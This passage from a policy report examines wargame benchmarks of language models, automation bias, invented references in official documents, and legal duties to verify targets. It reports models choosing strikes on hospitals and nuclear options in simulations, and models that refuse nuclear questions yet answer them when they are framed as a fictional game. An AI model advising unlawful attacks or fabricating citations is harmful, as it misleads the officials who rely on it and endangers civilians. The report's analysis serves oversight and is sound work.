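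A larger test produced much lower figures. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the Pentagon.

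GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. Part of it comes from how nuclear use was counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a game counted if it included at least one nuclear strike. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of a strike each turn would use nuclear weapons in more than a quarter of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, because Payne's models faced mounting losses in a game that rewarded force, while those in the benchmark answered a single question. The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike outside Payne's game.

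The benchmark's more worrying result for anyone who wants advice is that the models answered inconsistently. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that a second answer might be very different.

### Unlawful targets

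The law of war requires armed forces to attack only military objectives, not civilian objects. Some objects, such as railways and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians. Attacking one can be lawful if the object contributes effectively to military action, its destruction offers a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's method to test how models choose targets. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 30 simulations each. In every simulation, one model controlled all six nations for 14 turns and picked three actions per nation per turn from a menu of 30. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets.

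The menu labelled civilian targets with names such as "Civilian Hospital" and "Refugee Camp", so a model that chose one had not misidentified it. At Minab, by contrast, US forces struck a school that their records listed as a military site.

Drinkall uses four measures:

- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation.
- The dual-use target rate is the same average for targets that serve both soldiers and civilians.
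- The mean casualty value is the average number of expected civilian deaths per civilian or dual-use strike.
- The maximum casualty value is the figure for the worst strike in each simulation, averaged over all simulations.

Each target has a fixed casualty value, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. Drinkall set each value by averaging the death tolls of the three deadliest real attacks he could clearly identify on that type of target in the past decade. The values therefore represent bad cases, and he recommends using them only to compare models.

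In his scenario, a country called Oceana launches a surprise attack on neighbouring Eastland at six in the morning. Missiles hit radar sites, airfields and coastal cities, and troops land in the north. Paxon, a distant power with ties to Eastland, puts its forces on alert. Suppose Eastland responds by striking a warship, a railway station and a bridge, and later a hospital, while the other nations strike only military targets.

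The warship does not count towards any measure. The simulation has one civilian strike, on the hospital, and two dual-use strikes, on the station and the bridge. Their casualty values are 210, 30 and 5, so the mean is about 82 and the maximum is 210. Without the hospital, the mean would be 17.5 and the maximum 30. The station and the bridge might be lawful targets if Oceana's army depends on them. The menu defines the hospital as purely civilian, so a commander who approved that attack would be breaking the law. Because the law binds the commander, not the software, Drinkall measures the risk that a model will advise unlawful attacks.

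| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian target rate | Dual-use target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Every model sometimes chose civilian targets. The only statistically reliable difference in civilian target rate is between Llama and Gemini, and the dual-use rates are too close to tell the models apart. Across all models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the crisis to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have missed this increase.

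All three models averaged roughly five civilian strikes per simulation in which any occurred. They seem to have differed mainly in how often simulations included civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes those simulations had, though Gemini's average comes from only five simulations. This suggests that a short trial can mislead a buyer, since someone who ran Gemini five times would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing no civilian strikes.

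Drinkall also looked for regional bias by placing the same crisis in the South China Sea, the Middle East or Eastern Europe. The region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes but some effect on dual-use strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini chose 82 percent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 56 percent more in Eastern Europe, while Llama chose 48 percent more in Eastern Europe. With ten simulations per model and region, the test could easily have missed a smaller bias.

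Drinkall's test uses invented countries, so it can't reveal bias about real ones. Jensen and colleagues used real countries, and the models they tested chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea but only 10 percent when advising the United States. The researchers decline to call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. In a small sample of answers they read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

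### The missing human baseline

Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his game remarkably high by historical standards, as no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But real leaders know that a nuclear strike will kill people, whereas players know that no one will die. A human player about to lose Payne's game on the last turn might also use nuclear weapons. The fair comparison is with people playing the same game, which none of Payne, Drinkall, or Jensen and colleagues made.

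*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national-security experts and language models responded to a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses can be more aggressive than the experts' and shift when the scenario changes. Drinkall reports that the models also differed from the experts in how readily they suggested using autonomous weapons.

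This is better evidence of a real tendency to escalate than any of the experiments without people, since people and models faced the same crisis. But the game had no nuclear options, so it does not show whether Payne's models were more willing to use nuclear weapons than people would have been. A human baseline for nuclear use would need many participants, because experts disagree sharply.

### Three objections

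One objection is that the models treat the crisis as fiction, and writing a thriller in which a president launches missiles is not the same as recommending a launch. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) provides some support for this. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game about a fictional resource called "oranium".

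The objection is a good reason to doubt that the rates in these games would carry over to a real crisis. It is much less reassuring about military software, because staff officers also play war games, test plans against an imagined enemy, and prepare for wars that may never happen. A model that stops being cautious whenever a request looks like an exercise would do so for much of this work, and an officer could later use the resulting plan in a real war.

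Critics can also attribute the models' aggression to the options and prompts they were given. Half of the actions Drinkall offered were strikes, and he accepts that this may have encouraged aggression. Payne went further, telling the models in one scenario that "Success requires decisive nuclear action" and in another that "all options must be considered" because the alternative was national annihilation. His models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may be responsible, but a sensible player might also have avoided concessions, because the game took territory from the less forceful side and several prompts warned that backing down would be disastrous.

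Payne answers a related criticism, that his Cold War setting primed the models, by pointing out that they behaved very differently with the same briefings. When GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in a scenario about an alliance, neither side went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration, so the menu does not force escalation. Payne's reply supports the comparisons between models but does little to defend the overall rates, since the prompts could have made all three models escalate more.

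In Drinkall's simulations, six nations each take three actions per turn for 14 turns, which makes 252 choices per simulation. Picking at random from the menu of actions would produce about 42 civilian strikes. Llama, the worst of the three models, made between three and four. An officer who follows the law would make none, regardless of how many were on the menu. The models clearly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough to get through 252 choices without hitting one.

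Jensen and colleagues tested the objection by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and more often on other topics. Across all topics, they proposed 40 alternatives. At least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of these to the answer the model had usually given without the extra option. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The fixed menu therefore distorted the results somewhat but did not create them. No one has tested Payne's and Drinkall's menus this way.

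The last objection is that no country is known to let a language model decide on war. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in some form, to leave any decision on nuclear use to people, and Payne writes that nobody proposes giving these decisions to a model. The objection is correct, so none of the simulated wars shows what would happen if a model gave a government bad advice. People would have a chance to reject the advice, and these experiments did not test whether they would.

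A model can influence a decision even when a person makes it. Commanders usually choose among a few plans, called courses of action, that their staff have prepared. If a model drafts three plans that all begin with air strikes, the commander can reject all three without considering a blockade.

### Software that drafts courses of action

The US military has been buying software for this work. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for planning, and Thunderforge, a project the Pentagon awarded to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025. The Pentagon planned to introduce Thunderforge first at its commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, where it would "produce draft operations plans and orders" and test them in automated wargames, under human oversight. Drinkall's survey ends in mid-2025 and relies on contracts and announcements,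 so it is better evidence of what the military wanted to buy than of what officers now use.

None of the experiments tested these products. Llama 3.1 chose the most civilian targets in Drinkall's test, but Defense Llama has had further training and may behave better or worse. Instructions, reference documents and filters can also change what a model recommends. The results therefore give little basis for predicting what any one product will do, but they are a strong reason to test each finished product in long crises, with and without deadlines, and to repeat each test many times.

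They are also evidence of a hazard, something that could cause harm, rather than of harm that has occurred. No death has been publicly traced to a model's advice on the use of force. This is only modest reassurance, because the armed forces that would hold the records have good reason to keep them secret.

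## Why checking fails

In most of the cases so far, somebody read or approved the faulty material before it caused trouble. Ministers approved policies with invented references, a police force submitted a report about a match that never took place, and military reviewers accepted a school as a naval facility. These people seldom checked the material against outside sources.

### What counts as verification

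Verification needs a source that does not depend on the model. To verify a reference, an official finds the article on the journal's website or in a library catalogue and compares the author, title and year. The official then reads enough of the article to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it, because a model can cite a real article for a claim that does not appear in it.

A careful reader may notice a contradiction or an absurd number in a draft, but an invented study usually contradicts nothing else on the page, so reading alone may not expose it. Signing off on a document shows that someone accepts it, but they may not have looked anything up. If an official asks a second model whether the first was right, that answer also needs to be verified.

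A chatbot can still help find a source. If it supplies a link and the official reads the article on the journal's site, the check is sound, because the article exists independently of the chatbot. Judge Wingate's new rule that staff attach printed copies of all cited cases works the same way, provided the copies come from a legal database.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle false output. It distinguishes between scepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). An official can suspect an error but have no time to check, or can check in the wrong place and find nothing wrong. Nearly all the experiments measured reliance, and few measured scepticism directly, so they show whether people followed a false answer but seldom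 show where the checking failed.

### Fluent text looks checked

A clean paragraph with complete references is a fair sign that a human writer spent time with the sources, but not that a language model did, because a model can format a false reference as neatly as a true one. AGI reports that Divna Haslam, the psychologist named as the author of a paper that does not exist, called the reference disturbing because it looked real enough to convince a casual reader.

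Explanations can make users check answers less. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, when answers came with explanations, users thought they were better, asked fewer follow-up questions, and relied more on incorrect answers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a related finding that, in office-type work, people given fluent assistance felt they understood a subject well although they had learned the least.

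### Checking costs more than generating

A chatbot can write 67 references in about a minute. If a person needs five minutes to look up each one, checking them all takes more than five and a half hours. These times are assumptions, but the gap is so large that their exact values hardly matter. False references take the longest to check, because one good search result can show that an article exists, but someone who suspects that it doesn't has to try several databases and perhaps write to the supposed author.

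Fully checking a model's output can use up most of the time the model saved, which gives a busy office a reason to skip it. Staff may also lack the capacity to check. After an Australian parliamentary committee published a submission with false AI-generated information about a third party, Senator Richard Colbeck asked how far committee staff could check such material, according to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*.

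Experiments suggest that people check AI output better when checking takes less effort. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone.

A cheaper option is to look up a random sample. If a list has N references, F of them false, and someone checks k, the chance of finding at least one false reference is

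1 − [(N − F)/N × (N − F − 1)/(N − 1) × … ], with k fractions in the brackets.

South Africa's draft AI policy had at least 6 false references among 67. If exactly 6 were false, a check of five references chosen at random would miss them all with a probability of 61/67 × 60/66 × 59/65 × 58/64 × 57/63, or about 62 percent. Each fraction is the chance that the next reference is genuine, given that all the earlier ones were. The table also covers the Home Affairs white paper, where 102 of 148 references were unverifiable.

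| References checked at random | AI policy: chance of finding a false one | White paper: chance of finding an unverifiable one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 69% |
| 3 | 25% | 97% |
| 5 | 38% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 64% | More than 99.9% |
| 20 | 89% | More than 99.9% |

The false references in the AI policy alone would therefore not show that nobody had checked. The minister's admission about the bibliography is better evidence.

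With the white paper, by contrast, anyone who looked up three references at random would almost certainly have found a problem, so either nobody checked even three or somebody ignored the result. Some of the 102 faulty references were real titles with wrong details, which a lenient checker might have let pass. But even if only half were complete inventions, three checks would have found an invented one 72 percent of the time, and five checks 88 percent.

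Checking a sample of references can show that a list contains false ones, but it is unlikely to find them all. Checking twenty randomly chosen references in the AI policy would have found all six false ones only about once in 2,600 attempts. If a sample turns up one invented study, somebody has to check the whole list.

### Each reviewer relies on the others

Official documents can contain errors even after many people have worked on them. A drafter may expect the legal team to check the references, while the legal team assumes that the drafter took them from real articles.

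Something like this may have happened to Maxim Topaz, a professor at the Columbia School of Nursing who has studied AI for 15 years. He used an AI app to polish a scientific paper, and it inserted a false citation that passed several layers of peer review before one editor noticed it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. Topaz then led an audit of millions of biomedical papers, which found more than 4,000 citations of non-existent research in nearly 3,000 of them. That is a tiny share of the total, but authors, reviewers and editors had all had a chance to catch each one. Topaz said none had been corrected or retracted.

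A similar misunderstanding could arise in Australia's parliamentary inquiries. AGI reports that the chair of the committee that received the false Haslam reference told the Guardian that a committee's job is to accept evidence as presented, but also to question it during the inquiry. Submitters could take this to mean that the committee will check their sources, while the committee may expect them to have done so already.

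Adding reviewers can make checking worse if each relies on the others. Suppose a reviewer who knows that nobody else will look catches half of all errors, but three reviewers who share the job each catch only 10 percent because they trust the other two. Together, the three miss 73 percent of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), while the single reviewer misses 50 percent. These rates are invented, and three diligent reviewers would do far better than one, but the number of signatures on a document is a poor measure of how well anyone checked it.

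Diligent reviewers also add little if they all consult the same record, as they apparently did before the Minab strike.

### Deadlines shorten the review

People under a heavy mental load are especially likely to accept a machine's advice without checking it independently. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in a review of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, as cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

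A check that finds errors can still fail if a deadline leaves no time to correct them. Drilldown Reports, which submitted the false Haslam reference, found its errors too late. Its spokesperson told the Guardian that the company believed in human review and that "the human factor" had failed in uploading the right document. He called this a human error rather than an AI error, but it was both, since a person submitted a reference to a paper the model had invented.

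Military planners face the same problem with far more at stake. Suppose they have 1,000 targets, 1 percent of the records are wrong, and a review catches 90 percent of the errors. All of these rates are assumptions, because no armed force has published real ones. The number of wrong targets that remain is

1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.90) = 1.

A review that catches 90 percent of errors would, on average, miss one of the ten wrong targets on the campaign's list. If it misses each error independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one wrong target stays on the list.

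The review would also take 500 hours at half an hour per target, or five days for ten people who each work ten hours a day. Staff had only days to assess the targets for the first strikes on Iran. If the same ten people had two days, they could spend 12 minutes on each target. If they caught only 60 percent of the wrong targets in that time, four would remain.

The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. A reviewer may spot a mistyped coordinate in seconds, but will not discover that a record is outdated just by rereading it. If all ten errors were of that second kind, the reviewer could miss all ten, however long the review took.

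### Checks that rely on AI

An official who doubts a reference will probably search for it online. In some of the Australian cases that AGI reported, Google's AI service summarised an invented study as if it were real and cited the submission with the false reference as its source. The official could mistake Google's summary and the page on a parliamentary website for two separate confirmations, though both come from the same false reference.

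Google also summarised the paper attributed to Haslam, but the published accounts don't establish whether that summary arose this way. The model may instead have generated it from the title alone. Either way, the official's remedy is to ignore the summary and look for the paper in the journal where it supposedly appeared.

AI summaries can also cite real sources that don't support their claims. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the sources they cited. An official therefore has to open the link rather than rely on its presence.

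Some developers propose having a second model inspect the evidence and judge the first model's work. This can catch errors, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change such a judge's verdict, even when the judge could inspect the evidence. For example, if one model wrongly labels a building "military", a second model reviewing the label may start from that mistake. Telling the judge to ignore earlier claims is an imperfect solution because it can also remove helpful corrections.

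Automatic checking can work when it compares the output with independent records, as the Guardian's program did with the Australian submissions. A government office could run a similar program on every reference list before publication, at little cost per document.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

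*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment in a national-security setting, predates most of the cases in government. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

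Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least AI background and 16 percent for those with the most. Less skilled people also switched more often. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score.

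These figures measure how often people changed their answers, not how often the advice misled them. Because switching is sensible when the adviser is right, the curve is better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time the researchers counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in the easier rounds, where they could see the features they needed. Cadets did so in 3.9 percent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent, including rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after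 adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this. Cadets were right in 77 percent of practice rounds and civilians in 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when ChatGPT had already made AI familiar.

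Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is probably inflated. The number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so they apparently included rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

Neither experiment involved text from a language model. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a model's help, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

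The model's citations made physicians easier to persuade, whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted correct advice 34 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 percent with one. But physicians whose own answer was right kept it when the model was wrong 92 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 35 percent with one.

Participants decided for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so a physician who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to approve its source. The citation may therefore not have caused the whole drop. The result is still worrying for government reports, where citations are supposed to make claims more trustworthy. Blanchard and colleagues view citations more favourably, and in other experiments they were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. The two findings are compatible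 if a citation helps people who open it and find a mismatch, but misleads those who think it supports the error.

Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own field found much weaker evidence or none.

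That is reassuring about an experienced targeting analyst with enough time, but less so about a policy official with a list of 148 references, who may know little about the literature and care mainly about finishing the document. The aircraft experiments may understate the problem for such officials, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while someone who receives a finished draft has no earlier answer to defend. Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, which are the main danger when a model summarises a long file.

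### What helps people catch errors

General warnings about AI errors have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with medical students in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how the students used its diagnostic advice. Other interventions made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

Specific information works better. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, cited in the same review, participants who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. For a government chatbot, a useful notice might tell staff that the model often invents articles about small countries' laws and that they should look up every one.

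Showing a model's uncertainty can also help. When researchers matched a model's explanations to its internal confidence, they narrowed the gap between users' trust in the answers and the answers' accuracy. Highlighting the words a model was least confident about has also changed users' behaviour. Neither method solves the problem of confident errors, such as when a model correctly copies an outdated entry.

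*Trusting the Tool* cites research that found people also rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. An analyst could classify a building from the satellite picture before opening the model's summary. This takes longer, so it makes more sense for deciding on a strike or cancelling a grant than for writing a routine memo.

The cadets' results offer some support for training. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the civilians' rate hardly changed. Paying attention to test results is a good habit if the results are informative, but in this experiment advisers with either description were equally likely to be wrong.

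### A human in the loop

Governments often respond to concerns about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision, usually called keeping a "human in the loop". Having a person decide does have some value. The physicians did much better with a model than alone, and they rejected some of its mistakes. A person can also notice something that no model has detected, such as children in a playground.

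The promise to keep a human in the loop does not specify what that person will do. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who approves a target after reading only the model's summary is in the loop but cannot tell what the summary left out.

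Older military accidents show that people can trust automated systems too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down, according to Kahn and colleagues.

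A person and a model together can do worse than the model alone. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public used leading language models to identify medical conditions. They identified the conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their ordinary resources.

Human review is therefore enough only if reviewers catch enough errors, and their catch rate can be measured. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted plausible errors in a model's output and recorded what users did. A ministry could occasionally put a false reference into an internal draft, and a targeting office could add a known school to a practice target list. The share of planted errors that reviewers found would be a direct estimate of their catch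 rate. Safeguards would be needed to keep planted errors out of published documents and real strikes, but the results would be much better evidence than an assurance that a person had approved everything.

### If models get better

Another reply is that the problem will shrink as models improve. If models invent fewer studies, there will be fewer for people to miss, and official documents will probably contain fewer errors in total.

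People may check less as they see fewer mistakes. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) raises the same concern about medical language models. An official who has looked up a hundred references and found them all genuine will see little reason to check the next one.

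In the target example, suppose better software halves the number of wrong records from ten to five. If reviewers still catch 90 percent of them, an average of half a wrong target remains instead of one. If reviewers relax and catch 80 percent, one remains, as before. If they catch only 70 percent, 1.5 remain, so the better software leads to more wrong strikes. These rates are again assumed, and no study has measured the effect in targeting.

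However, some evidence suggests that people can catch most of an accurate system's mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested an AI system that helps doctors interpret lung tissue. The system displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but only 12 readings met the study's definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Accuracy improved overall. But these doctors could examine the tissue images themselves, whereas an official with a fluent policy draft has to find the evidence.

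Rarer errors are also harder to find with a spot check. A random check of 20 references would have had an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of the six false references in the AI policy. If there had been only one, the chance would have been 30 percent. That may be acceptable for a reading list, but when a single error could kill people, an office can't safely check less just because the model has improved. A better model also won't correct an outdated record unless someone gives it other sources to compare.

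## Who is responsible when the output is wrong

When a wrong output causes harm, an official can blame the chatbot, a superior can blame the official, and the agency and its supplier can blame each other. The law settles much of this by placing its main duties on whoever makes the decision, whatever tool they used. It deals less well with an error that many people each had a small chance to stop.

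### Four kinds of responsibility

Legal responsibility means a court can annul a decision, order compensation or punish someone. Professional responsibility means an employer or regulator can discipline a person for poor work. Contractual responsibility means a buyer and a supplier can make claims against each other under their contract. Political responsibility means ministers and agency heads have to explain themselves to parliaments and voters, who can remove them.

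The same error can involve several kinds of responsibility at once. Deloitte's refund was a contractual consequence, the suspension of South African officials was a professional one, and the ministers who presented the false references faced political consequences.

| Who | Legal | Professional | Contractual | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official who used the tool | Rarely a personal defendant; soldiers can face prosecution for war crimes | Discipline or dismissal | Only through their own employment contract | Little |
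| Superior who approved the result | Commanders can face prosecution for attacks they order | Discipline for poor supervision | Only through their own employment contract | Heavy for ministers and agency heads |
| Body that bought the tool | Courts can annul its decisions; the state answers for its armed forces | Sets the standards for its staff | Can claim refunds, but must keep to the terms of use | Inquiries and budget cuts |
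| Firm that built the tool | Possible liability for a defective product | Mostly reputation | Refunds, repairs or a lost contract | Hearings and new regulation |

The firm that built the model is often the hardest to hold liable. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the US Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The government may not have approved such specifications for a general-purpose chatbot, so it is uncertain whether this defence would cover a language-model developer. The warning requirement gives suppliers a reason to tell the Pentagon where their models fail.

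Contracts can also divide the work of checking. Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven. It may be right under its contract, but a contract between two parties does not remove the duties either owes to other people.

### Decisions need evidence and reasons

US courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". A decision fails this test in any of four situations, which the Supreme Court listed in 1983 and which the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) quotes:

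1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
4. Its explanation is too implausible to reflect a difference of view or the agency's expertise.

Suppose a chatbot invents a study which says that a type of clinic doesn't work, and an agency relies on it to close a clinic programme. If the agency had no other evidence, its explanation has no support and a court should overturn the decision. If it also had ten real studies with the same finding, the court might well uphold the decision.

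An agency's reasons for a decision also have to be genuine. In a 2019 case about the census, the Supreme Court rejected an explanation that did not match the record of how officials had decided. An agency that decides first and then asks a chatbot for reasons could therefore lose in court even if every reason is accurate.

A court may overlook an error that made no difference, a standard similar to the test for causal contribution. How readily it should do so is disputed. The Northern District of California treated a procedural mistake as harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the substance of the decision. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed a related Pentagon decision and accepted that the department had skipped mandatory steps, but called this harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply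 Chain Under FASCSA*.

None of these questions requires proof that anyone used AI. The judge in the HHS case blocked the grant rules without finding that a model had written the false references. Plaintiffs need to show that the evidence does not support the decision, and an invented study provides no support whether a chatbot or a person made it up. Proof of AI use can still help show that no official considered the reasons for the decision.

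### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

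The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, so neither is a party. Both are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists the duty to verify targets among these rules, and the US accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones, so the law does not demand certainty. A pilot under fire can do less to verify a target than a planner with several days and a satellite archive. Article 52 adds that when in doubt, attackers must presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is civilian. The US long disputed that this presumption was customary law, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has included a similar one since 2023.

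At Minab, the legal question is what the planners could practically have checked before they approved the school as a target. They would have had the same duty if they had worked entirely on paper. AI matters because it changes what planners can practically check. If software can search Iranian business listings in minutes, commanders have less excuse for not searching them. The attacker also chose the date, so lack of time is a weak defence.

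A state can breach this duty even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove who did what and that the person acted with intent or, in some courts, recklessness. The UN mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is well below what a conviction requires. An honest mistake by a careful officer is usually not a crime, although the officer's government may still owe an explanation and compensation.

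### Rules on AI use in late 2026

Unlike these older duties, which apply to the decision, newer rules apply to the technology. Most of the newer rules require tests, paperwork or disclosure but don't require anyone to verify each output.

The main guidance for US civilian agencies is a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, but it exempts national security systems. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. A tool that labels grants for cancellation might qualify as high-impact, depending on how closely officials follow the labels, but a chatbot that drafts a reference list for a policy paper probably would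 not.

Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon on 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the federal district court for the Northern District of California. The order keeps suppliers from forbidding lawful uses, but it doesn't add any check on the output.

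The Pentagon also has a directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, revised in 2023. It requires realistic testing and weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves also need approval from senior officials. As CSIS describes Maven, a person gives the order to strike, so the system probably falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive therefore does little to address cases where a person approves a bad target on screen.

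The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian use, it requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. But they need not disclose it if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act does not require the reviewer to open the sources, so a ministry could skim an AI-generated report that cites an invented study and publish it without a label.

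The version of Australia's federal policy on AI in government that took effect in December 2025 requires agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, name accountable officials and assess higher-risk uses. It exempts the defence portfolio. The government's model contract clauses also let agencies require consultants to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure would have warned the employment department about Deloitte's report earlier, but officials would still have had to look up the references.

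The best-documented measure in South Africa is the outside review of past documents that Home Affairs ordered. The review may expose old errors, but it does not require anyone to check future documents.

| Rule or measure | Main requirement | Does it require independent verification? |
|---|---|---|
| US evidence-and-reasons duty | The record must support the decision | Not expressly, but an agency that skips it may lose in court |
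| Duty to verify targets | Everything feasible to confirm a military target | Yes, where feasible |
| US guidance on high-impact AI | Tests, assessments and human oversight | Of the system, not of each output |
| Pentagon AI strategy | Contracts that allow any lawful use | No |
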